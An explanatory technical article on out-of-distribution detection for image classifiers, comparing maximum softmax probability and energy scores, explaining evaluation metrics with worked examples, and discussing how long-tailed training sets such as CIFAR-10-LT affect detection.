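# Softmax and energy scores for out-of-distribution detection, and their reliability under long-tailed training

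## What is out-of-distribution detection, and what is long-tailed training?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier was trained on. An input that belongs to one of those classes is called in-distribution (ID). Long-tailed training means training on a dataset in which a few classes supply most of the examples and many classes supply only a few each. Datasets from real applications often have a long tail, but researchers mostly test OOD detectors on classifiers whose training classes were equally common, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*.

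Skin cancer screening involves both out-of-distribution inputs and long-tailed training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification*, Mohseni, Yap and colleagues (2021) trained on magnified photographs of skin lesions from seven diagnoses. They left out an eighth, actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage, which then made up 439 of the 2,331 test images. An ordinary seven-class classifier gets all 439 wrong because it can only choose among the seven training diagnoses. Those diagnoses were also unevenly represented, with 15,609 of the roughly 26,400 training images showing ordinary moles and only 184 showing vascular lesions. A useful detector has to send the actinic keratoses, which are absent from the training set, to a dermatologist without also sending most of the vascular lesions, which are merely rare in it.

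*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines an input as in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classifier's known classes, and as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For a classifier of animals, a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID, while a sharp photograph of a car is OOD. Mistaking a mole for a melanoma is a different kind of error when both are known classes. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats detecting such errors as a related problem, called misclassification detection.

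### From image to probabilities

An image classifier works in three steps. A stack of layers first turns the pixels of an input x into a vector h(x), the penultimate features, which summarises the image in a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer then holds one weight vector w_y and one constant b_y for each class y, and computes a raw number per class, the logit:

f_y(x) = w_y · h(x) + b_y

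The softmax function finally turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all classes:

p_y(x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. They always sum to 100%, and every part of that sum goes to a known class. The formula has no term for "none of these". An unfamiliar image with logits of −8, −9 and −10 gets exactly the same three probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. (The energy score, the second of the two detectors below, keeps the information that this step throws away.)

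Training does not correct this, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, rewards a high probability for the correct class on the training images and has no term for out-of-distribution images. The exponential makes this worse by turning a modest lead in one logit into a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average top probability of 91%. Real out-of-distribution images can also receive high probabilities. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a network to name surgical instruments in gallbladder operations. Its average probability for the answer "grasper" was 79% on familiar footage and 94% on footage of robotic kidney surgery with instruments it had no class for.

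A classifier's outputs don't have to sum to one. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) replaced the softmax in an apple-leaf disease classifier with five separate yes-or-no outputs, one per class, which can all be low at once. Accuracy averaged over the classes was 94.2%, compared with 93.4% for softmax. But softmax is still the standard output, and most detectors have to work with it.

### A score and a threshold

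A post-hoc detector works on a trained classifier without changing its weights. It computes a score S(x), a single number, from the network's outputs or features and compares it with a threshold λ. If a higher score means "more in-distribution", the detector accepts x when S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some researchers, including Zhang and colleagues, flip the sign, but the method is equivalent. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is one score, defined as the probability of the top class. Another is the energy score, which combines all the logits before softmax.

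Post-hoc detectors are practical because an engineer can add one to a classifier already in service, without retraining it or collecting unknown inputs. Setting the threshold also requires only known inputs. If the engineer scores 1,000 held-out ID images and sets λ just above the 50th lowest score, 950 of them pass. The engineer then has no control over how many unknown inputs also pass, so an evaluation has to measure that number.

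### Judging a detector on ten inputs

Suppose a detector scores ten inputs. The six ID inputs get 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.72 and 0.55, and the four OOD inputs get 0.93, 0.61, 0.43 and 0.30. The two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as λ moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The six ID inputs and four OOD inputs form 24 pairs. Two ID inputs score higher than the OOD input at 0.93, five score higher than the one at 0.61, and all six score higher than each of the other two. The ID input therefore scores higher in 19 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 79.2%. Guessing gives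 50%, and below 50%, OOD inputs tend to score higher than ID inputs.

FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs accepted at that threshold. Lower is better. With only six ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all six, so λ drops to 0.55. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs that score 0.93 and 0.61, which makes FPR95 50%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still accept half of the OOD inputs.

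FPR95 is used as the name for two different quantities, and figures for one can't be compared with figures for the other. Wang and colleagues treat OOD as the class to be detected and report the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the same ten scores, catching all four OOD inputs means flagging everything up to 0.93, which also flags four of the six ID inputs, or 67%.

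AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how many of the inputs selected as one class belong to it, averaged over different cutoffs. If OOD is the class to find, we start from the lowest score and, at each OOD input, compute the share of inputs so far that are OOD: 1 of 1, 2 of 2, 3 of 4, and 4 of 8. The AUPR is the average of these shares, 81.3%. If ID is the class to find, the same procedure from the highest score gives 85.6%. Chance level is the share of the sought class in the data, here 40% for OOD and 60% for ID, so an AUPR is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which class the researchers sought and how common it was.

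If each ID input occurs ten times, the test holds 60 known inputs and 4 unknown ones, which is a more realistic mix for many uses. AUROC is still 79.2% and FPR95 is still 50%, but AUPR for finding the unknowns falls from 81.3% to 58.0% because each false alarm now occurs ten times. Of the three metrics, only AUPR reflects what a person checking the flagged cases would experience, provided the test has a similar mix to the one in use.

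Accuracy would be misleading on this second set, because a detector that accepts every input is right 60 times out of 64 (93.8%) but detects no out-of-distribution inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave this reason for preferring the threshold-free measures, and later work has mostly followed them.

None of these measures shows which ID inputs fall below the threshold. A detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs might reject 5% of every class, or half the images in one class out of ten and none from the others, and FPR95 would not reflect the difference. This matters when the training classes are unequal in size.

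### Long-tailed data

The class prior π_y is the share of the training set that belongs to class y. In a balanced set of ten classes, each prior is 10%. In a long-tailed set, the priors fall steeply from a few head classes, which have many examples, to the tail classes, which have few. The imbalance ratio ρ is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (2026) gives ratios from 10 to over 1,000 for real-world datasets. Mohseni and colleagues' skin lesion dataset has a ratio of about 85.

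Experimenters want to set ρ themselves, so they thin out balanced datasets. The most common small example starts from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, removed training images so that class sizes decay exponentially, and left the evaluation images as they were. The recipe, as *ELF* (2020) writes it, is n_c = nμ^c, with n = 5,000 and c counting the classes from 0 to 9. For ρ = 100 the factor μ is about 0.6, so each class keeps roughly 60% as many images as the one before. The classes follow the alphabet:

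| Class | Training images | Class prior |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 5,000 | 40.3% |
| Automobile | 2,997 | 24.2% |
| Bird | 1,796 | 14.5% |
| Cat | 1,077 | 8.7% |
| Deer | 645 | 5.2% |
| Dog | 387 | 3.1% |
| Frog | 232 | 1.9% |
| Horse | 139 | 1.1% |
| Ship | 83 | 0.7% |
| Truck | 50 | 0.4% |

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) counts the first three classes of CIFAR-10-LT as head and the last three as tail. The head holds 79% of the images and the tail 2%.

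The test set stays balanced, with 1,000 images per class, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. Trucks make up one in 248 training images but one in ten test images. A network that favours airplanes on ambiguous images therefore does well on its training distribution and badly on the test set. Cao and colleagues found a strong bias of this kind with just two classes. They deleted 90% of the negative reviews from a set of film reviews and trained a text classifier in the ordinary way. It misclassified 2.9% of positive reviews and 70.8% of negative ones.

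CIFAR-10-LT is also smaller than CIFAR-10, with 12,406 training images instead of 50,000. If a detector does worse on CIFAR-10-LT, the cause may be the imbalance or the smaller training set. Separating the two effects would require a balanced training set of the same size, with about 1,240 images per class.

Two other long-tailed datasets have more classes. CIFAR-100-LT has 100 classes and, at ρ = 100, 10,847 training images. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes and 115,846 images, with 1,280 in the largest class and 5 in the smallest, a ratio of 256. The meaning of "tail" varies between datasets. On ImageNet-LT, *Equilibrium contrastive learning for imbalanced image classification* (2026) limits its "few-shot" group to classes with at most 20 training images. By that rule, even the truck class in CIFAR-10-LT, which has 50 images, would count as medium.

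"Long tail" can also refer to the OOD data itself. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses 26 common skin conditions as the known classes and 199 rare ones as the unknown inputs that a detector should flag. In CIFAR-10-LT, the tail classes are known, so a detector that flags a truck as OOD has made a mistake. A clinic may well face both situations, with some rare diseases in the training set and others missing from it.

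### The unknown inputs

Researchers take OOD inputs from other datasets. For CIFAR-10-LT, Wang and colleagues use six: Textures (surface patterns), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (other objects), and LSUN and Places365 (mostly scenes). For CIFAR-100-LT, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100. For ImageNet-LT, they drew 50,000 images from 1,000 other ImageNet classes. A borrowed dataset may well contain images of in-distribution classes, such as airplanes for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues used versions in which each image is classified as in-distribution or OOD by what it shows, and Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR.

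Near OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far OOD inputs plainly differ from them. *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near OOD inputs as differing from the training data only in class, and far OOD inputs as also differing in how the image looks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 images are near OOD and images of house numbers are far OOD. For a network trained on skin diseases, a disease left out of training is near OOD and a photograph of a car is far OOD.

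On natural images, near inputs are generally harder to detect than far ones, partly because of how the test sets are sorted. ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes made it hard to decide by content what counts as near, so Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. When test sets are sorted by content alone, far inputs can be harder to detect. On the surgical footage of Gutbrod and colleagues, MSP reached an AUROC of 50.2% on near inputs, which were other operations, and only 32.5% on far ones, which were bowel polyps and eye surgery. The instrument classifier had a "No-Instrument" class, and it assigned the polyp images to that class with higher scores than it gave on familiar footage.

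## Why does the maximum softmax probability separate known from unknown inputs?

For a classifier with K classes, of which k gets the highest logit, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

S_MSP(x) = max_y p_y(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−(f_k(x) − f_j(x))))

The second form follows from dividing the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(f_k(x)). It depends only on the gaps between the top logit and the others. The score is close to 100% when the top logit is far above all the others, and at most 50% when another logit equals it.

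Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the score in 2016 as a baseline for later methods, and it has no settings to tune. They train a classifier in the ordinary way, run its test set and a set of unknown inputs through it, and record the top probability for each input. They then compute AUROC and AUPR from the two sets of probabilities.

### A ranking is enough

A detector can work well even if the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% probability are right. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would change neither. If all known inputs scored 99% and all unknown ones 95%, the detector would be perfect, even though 95% is far too high for an input that belongs to none of the classes.

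Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a digit classifier on random noise. Its top probability averaged 91% on the noise, but the AUROC was still 90% because most real MNIST digits scored higher.

In language models too, the maximum softmax probability can rank answers well while being poorly calibrated. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets. The maximum probabilities were consistently too high, but for the ten most accurate models, they were higher for right answers than for wrong ones significantly more often than chance in 99 of 100 tests. More accurate models also ranked their answers better (a correlation of 0.83), with GPT-4 Turbo reaching the highest AUROC, 86%, but they were not reliably better calibrated. The study tested whether the probabilities could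 identify wrong answers to ordinary questions, so it does not show that they can detect out-of-distribution inputs.

### The 2016 experiments

For photographs, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained one residual network on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, and took their unknown inputs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene. For digits, they used a small three-layer network and tested it on notMNIST, a set of characters from computer typefaces. For text, they trained a network on *Wall Street Journal* articles to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, then ran it on tweets and weblogs.

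| Known inputs | Unknown inputs | Mean MSP on unknown inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST characters | 92% | 85% |
| Newswire | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newswire | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The weblog result is the weakest, which Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute to weblogs being closer in style to newswire than tweets are. It also counts for less because a word in a weblog is still a noun or a verb, so the network has a correct class for it and the word is not OOD by the definition used for images. Their tests on unseen topics are closer to the image tests. A classifier trained on 15 subjects of online discussion scored 75% against five subjects left out of training, and one trained on 40 subjects of Reuters news scored 95% against 12 others.

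The score is also lower for known inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Misclassified CIFAR-10 images had a mean top probability of 80%, not far above the 72% for SUN scenes. A low MSP may therefore indicate an unknown class or a difficult example of a known one.

### Why the score falls on unfamiliar inputs

The cross-entropy loss for an image x of class y is −log p_y(x). Each training step raises the true class's logit in proportion to 1 − p_y(x) and lowers every other logit in proportion to that class's probability. These changes would stop only if p_y(x) reached 1, which requires an infinite gap between the true class's logit and the others. Training therefore keeps widening the gap for the training images, and also for new images of the same classes because they share the same features. Nothing in the loss widens the gap for other kinds of images.

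Suppose a ten-class network gives a truck a logit of 10 for "truck" and 0 for every other class. Its MSP is 99.96%. A tractor, which isn't one of the ten classes, has wheels like an automobile's, a body a little like a truck's and perhaps a field behind it, as horses often do. If the network gives it logits of 3 for "automobile", 4 for "truck", 2 for "horse" and 0 for the other seven classes, the MSP is 61%, because the largest logit is smaller and closer to the others.

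Measurements on trained networks are consistent with this explanation. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the average logits of known and unknown images in a network trained on CIFAR-10 and in two versions of CLIP (a model trained on images and captions) with ImageNet as the known data. Known images had a higher top logit and lower logits for the remaining classes than unknown images.

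Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, traced the pattern to the last layer. Leaving out the bias, which tends to be small, a logit is the product of three quantities:

w_y · h(x) = ‖w_y‖ ‖h(x)‖ cos θ_y

Here ‖h(x)‖ is the length of the feature vector and θ_y is the angle between it and the weight vector of class y. Trained networks tend to have weight vectors of similar length, spread evenly in direction, with each class's features clustered around that class's weight vector. An unfamiliar image tends to produce a shorter feature vector, because a convolutional filter responds most strongly to the pattern it has learned, and that pattern is often missing. Any familiar patterns in the image occur in unusual combinations, so the feature vector points between the class weight vectors.

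Pearce and colleagues combined the two effects in a simplified formula, which assumes perfectly even spacing and weight vectors of length one:

S_MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖h‖ (cos θ_max + 1/(K − 1))))

where cos θ_max is the cosine for the best-matching class. With ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give 99.96%. Shortening the vector to 4 lowers the score to 86%, and lowering the cosine to 0.5 as well brings it to 56%.

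To test the spacing, they trained a small network on three of the MNIST digits with its last-layer weights frozen in various arrangements, and used pictures of clothing as the unknown inputs. The network classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly with every arrangement, but the AUROC was high only when the weights were evenly spaced or left free to train. To test the filtering, they shrank the digits to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and fed the network more than 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently contained visible traces of digits.

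Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose a similar idea, the familiarity hypothesis, under which detectors based on logits succeed because they detect the absence of familiar features. If that is right, an unknown object with familiar features will pass as known, no matter how many new features it also has, and a known object that is half hidden may be flagged as unknown.

### The floor at 1/K

K probabilities that sum to 1 can't all be below 1/K, so the MSP of a ten-class network is never below 10%, whatever its training set. Training on a balanced set also tends to move the score towards that minimum when the input carries no usable information.

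Imagine a network that must give the same probabilities q_y for every image. Its average loss is −Σ π_y log q_y, where π_y is the class prior, and the loss is smallest when q_y = π_y. The best blind guess is therefore the class shares of the training set. With K equally common classes every share is 1/K, so the blind guess gets the lowest MSP possible. (With unequal classes, the largest one gets more than 1/K.)

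Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that real networks drift towards the best constant prediction, which is the best guess possible without seeing the input. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly altered data, such as noisy photographs, or sketches instead of photographs. The easier it was to tell the altered data from the training data, the closer the predictions came to this constant. Their explanation agrees with Pearce and colleagues' account. Altered inputs fit the learned weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constant bias terms dominate the output. Together, these terms approximate the best constant prediction.

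Most of this data showed known classes in a new style, so it is only indirect evidence about new classes. The drift also has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network. Unfamiliar photographs usually score well above the floor. SUN scenes averaged 72% on a network whose floor was 10%, and 56% on one whose floor was 1%. The detector works because known images score even higher.

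### High confidence far from the data

Some unknown inputs also get a high maximum softmax probability. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind, make a confident prediction on almost any input if it is multiplied by a large enough number.

A linear classifier with two classes shows why. Let an input be a pair of measurements (x₁, x₂), and let the logits be f_A = x₁ and f_B = x₂. For the input (0.6, 0.4) the gap is 0.2 and the MSP is 55%, which is close to a coin toss. Now multiply the input by α. The gap becomes 0.2α:

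| α | Input | Gap | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| 10 | (6, 4) | 2 | 88.1% |
| 50 | (30, 20) | 10 | 99.995% |

If all the training data had measurements between 0 and 1, the last input is far from all of it, yet it gets the highest confidence of the three. The only exceptions are inputs exactly on the boundary, where x₁ = x₂.

The proof extends this to deep networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function (plus a constant) inside each. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and return. A line running outwards from the origin therefore crosses only finitely many regions and ends in one that extends to infinity. From there on, the network behaves like the linear classifier above, so the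 gaps grow in proportion to α and the MSP tends to 1. The theorem only requires that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax doesn't help, because an α that is T times larger restores the original gaps between them. The softmax doesn't cause the problem either. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training points. Far from the data, all those logits approach zero, so every class probability approaches 1/K.

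How much this matters for images is less clear, because pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until their networks gave it 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 for the MNIST network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. After they clipped the results back to the legal pixel range, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence. This may be less serious in practice than it sounds, since clipping after an eightfold increase leaves an almost white image. Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem. When Hein and colleagues adjusted noise images within the legal range to raise the CIFAR-10 network's confidence, mean confidence on them reached 100% and the AUROC fell to 3.5%, meaning the noise nearly always received higher confidence than real photographs.

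Training on such adjusted noise, with a penalty for confident answers, lowered confidence on ordinary noise to the minimum possible, 10.0% for CIFAR-10 and 1.0% for CIFAR-100. But it left the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs unchanged at 76%, and scaling inputs still produced confident predictions, as the theorem requires. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead changes the network by adding an extra class, and proves that this class outweighs all the original ones far enough from the data.

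### When softmax confidence works

The theorem is compatible with the drift towards the floor because the two concern different ways of being far from the data. Multiplying an image by a constant strengthens the features it already has, while noise or a change of subject tends to remove them. Pearce and colleagues argue that simple two-dimensional plots have led to too much emphasis on scaling. In two dimensions, the obvious way to make an outlier is to move a point far from the data, and the network has no complex features to extract. Unfamiliar photographs differ from familiar ones in content but have the same pixel range.

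Pearce and colleagues also estimated the sources of MSP's errors on ordinary benchmarks. They trained a network on each of five small image datasets and used the other four as unknown inputs. MSP averaged an AUROC of 87.7%. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, averaged 88.4%, and a statistical model of where the training features lie averaged 92.6%. They attributed the 4.2-point gap between entropy and the statistical model to unknown inputs landing in confident regions and to ambiguous training classes. They attributed the remaining 7.4 points, up to a perfect score, to known and unknown images producing the same features. This last figure is probably too high, since it also includes any error in the statistical model.

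Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence that known and unknown inputs overlap in feature space, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both kinds of input, which no real detector has, and it still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from a set of similar images of other classes. Even with the largest model they tried, the AUROC was more than five points short of perfect. In a smaller experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required features that distinguish dogs from cats, and the two overlapped heavily. No score computed from the logits can remove this overlap, because the logits are computed from the features.

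Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, showed that the best possible rule for detecting unknown inputs is to flag x when the ratio P_out(x) / P_in(x) is above some constant, where P_out and P_in are the densities of unknown and known inputs. Thresholding the top probability is the best rule for a different task, declining to answer when the answer is likely to be wrong. A classifier estimates how probable each known class is, given that the input is known. These probabilities don't measure the ratio, so making them more accurate would not solve the problem of detecting unknown inputs.

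Correct class probabilities alone would not make the MSP separate known from unknown inputs. Suppose a perfect classifier of cats and dogs also receives images of foxes. One blurred image has a 45% chance of being a cat, 45% of being a dog and 10% of being a fox. The classifier leaves out the fox and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 100%, so the MSP is 50%. Another image has a 9% chance of being a cat, 1% of being a dog and 90% of being a fox, and its MSP is 90%. The detector would therefore flag the first image, which probably shows a known class, and accept the second, which probably shows a fox. MSP works because of how trained networks happen to respond to unfamiliar inputs.

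Li and colleagues found both kinds of mistake in networks trained on ImageNet. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which lowers the top probability even though every object is known. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only around 60%. The networks were also as confident about striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as about ImageNet's own images, and detection was close to chance.

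## What does the energy score measure that softmax confidence discards?

The energy score, which combines all the logits before softmax rescales them, comes from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that proposed it as a replacement for the MSP on any trained classifier. With a temperature T, normally set to 1, it is

E(x) = −T log Σ_y exp(f_y(x)/T)

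Known inputs tend to have low energy, so the detector uses −E(x) as its score, with higher values for inputs that look in-distribution. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give −E = log(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 2.41. Subtracting 10 from each logit, to get −8, −9 and −10, leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers −E to −7.59.

The exponential lets the largest logit dominate the sum. At T = 1, −E is at least the largest logit and exceeds it by at most log K, which is about 2.3 for ten classes.

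### From the Gibbs distribution to a score

The name comes from statistical physics, where a system spends more of its time in states with low energy. The Gibbs distribution gives each state a probability proportional to exp(−energy/T). An energy-based model applies the same formula to data. It assigns an energy E(x, y) to each pair of an input and a label, low if the two fit together, and the probability of label y for input x is then

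p(y|x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σ_j exp(−E(x, j)/T)

Setting E(x, y) = −f_y(x) and T = 1 turns the Gibbs distribution into the softmax function. Any softmax classifier therefore defines a Gibbs distribution over its labels, with the negative logits as energies. Physicists call the denominator the partition function, and −T times its logarithm is the Helmholtz free energy E(x), a single energy for x regardless of its label.

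The derivation can go one step further and treat the input as random too. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write the joint density as p(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Z, where Z is a total over all possible inputs and labels. Adding up over the labels and taking logarithms gives

log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z

The first line of the derivation assumes that the logits describe the distribution of inputs, but ordinary training only fits the probabilities of the labels for each input. If the assumption held, ranking inputs by −E would be the same as ranking them by density (how common such inputs are), because Z is the same for every input. The claim that energy detects unknown inputs because they lie where training data are sparse is based on this equivalence.

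### How training lowers the energy of known inputs

For a training image x of class y, the cross-entropy loss at T = 1 is

L = −log p_y(x) = −f_y(x) + log Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Each step raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p_y and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities, and these changes have opposite effects on E(x). If the logits could move freely, a small step of size η would change −E by

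η (p_y(1 − p_y) − Σ_{j≠y} p_j²)

If the correct class has a probability of 70% and the other two have 20% and 10%, the bracket is 0.21 − 0.05 = 0.16, so the energy E falls. If the correct class has only 10% and the others have 70% and 20%, the bracket is 0.09 − 0.53 = −0.44, so the energy rises. Training therefore raises the energy of an image that the network gets badly wrong, and lowers it once the correct class has the highest probability. A trained network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so most of them end up with low energy.

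Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, give a shorter version of this argument, in which the correct class's term dominates the sum, so raising that logit raises the whole score. As with MSP, new images of the known classes also get higher scores, and unknown images keep lower scores only to the extent that they lack the learned features.

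### Where the two scores disagree

Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax probability gives an exact relation between the scores at T = 1:

log S_MSP(x) = max_y f_y(x) + E(x)

or, rearranged, −E(x) = max_y f_y(x) − log S_MSP(x). MSP is thus what remains of −E after the top logit has cancelled out. Logits of (10, 1, 0) and (5, −4, −5) both give an MSP of 99.98%, but −E is 10.0 for the first and 5.0 for the second.

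The energy paper compares a similar pair of real images. The known image has an MSP of 1.00 and the unknown one 0.99, while their −E scores are 11.19 and 7.11. The much wider gap in energy doesn't by itself make energy a better detector, because both scores rank the known image higher, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking. For the same reason, the paper's histograms, in which softmax scores cluster near 1 and energies spread out smoothly, don't by themselves show that energy is better. Energy can do better only if it ranks some pairs of images differently.

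MSP depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, so it can score an unknown image higher than a known one. For example, in a ten-class network, a truck that looks somewhat like a car might get logits of 12 for "truck", 8 for "automobile" and −2.5 for each of the other eight classes. Its MSP is 98.2% and its −E is 12.0. An unknown image might get a top logit of 6 and −0.67 for each of the other nine classes. Its MSP is 98.9%, higher than the truck's, but its −E is only 6.0, so only energy ranks the two images correctly.

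Energy can also make mistakes that MSP avoids. For a given top logit, −E goes up as MSP goes down. An image with one logit of 10 and nine of 0 has a −E of 10.0. If a second logit rises to 10, MSP drops to 50% while −E increases to 10.7. Under the energy score, a strong second class is therefore further evidence that the image is known. That helps with a photograph of two known objects, but not with an unknown object that resembles two known classes.

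*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) describes both scores as the top logit plus a correction from the other logits, positive for energy and negative for MSP. Which correction helps, if either, depends on the network. MSP did best on ResNet-50d, energy did best on MobileNetV3, and the top logit alone did best on Swin Transformer.

### The 2020 results

The energy paper compared the scores on a WideResNet, a residual network with wide layers, trained on CIFAR-10. It used six sets of unknown images, among them iSUN, another collection of scenes, and two versions of LSUN, one cropped and one resized:

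| Unknown images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| LSUN (cropped) | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN (resized) | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

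Using energy instead of MSP lowered average FPR95 by 18 points but raised AUROC by only one. AUPR fell slightly, from 97.92 to 97.83. On Textures and SVHN, energy had a better FPR95 but a worse AUROC than MSP.

These figures are compatible because FPR95 measures a single point on the curve and AUROC averages over the whole curve. For example, detector A might score 20 known and 10 unknown inputs. Five of the unknown inputs score higher than only the three lowest-scoring known inputs, and the other five score lower than every known input. That makes 15 wrongly ordered pairs out of 200, for an AUROC of 92.5%. To accept 19 of the 20 known inputs, the detector must also accept the five higher-scoring unknown inputs, so FPR95 is 50%.

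Detector B misranks only three unknown inputs, but it scores each of them higher than five known ones. The number of wrongly ordered pairs is again 15, so AUROC is unchanged, while FPR95 falls to 30%. AUPR, with known inputs as the positive class, drops from 96.9% to 96.4% because the misranked unknown inputs are higher in the ranking.

The WideResNet results fit this pattern. Energy moved many unknown images below the 95% threshold, but those still above it scored higher than more of the known images than they had under softmax. This must have happened for Textures and SVHN, because the area under the curve was smaller with energy, so the curve must have been worse somewhere. Switching to energy would have greatly helped an engineer who has to accept 95% of known inputs, but it might have hurt one who could use a stricter threshold and reject half of them.

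The gain was smaller on other training sets. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, FPR95 fell from 80.41 to 73.60 and AUROC rose from 75.53 to 79.56. With SVHN, FPR95 fell from 22.52 to 13.83. The large gain on CIFAR-10 may also depend on the network. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) lists OpenOOD leaderboard scores for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Energy has a worse FPR95 than softmax confidence there, at 61.3 against 48.2 for near OOD inputs and 41.7 against 31.7 for far ones.

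### Does energy track the density of the inputs?

Xu and Yang still describe the energy score as "provably aligned with the input density", much as the energy paper did. The difficulty is that the loss doesn't determine the energy. Add the same number c(x) to every logit of an image, where c can be any function of the image:

f′_y(x) = f_y(x) + c(x)

Adding c(x) to every logit for an image x leaves the probabilities, loss and accuracy unchanged, but it changes −E(x) to −E(x) + c(x). Since c(x) can differ from image to image, it can make the energy score rank the images in any order.

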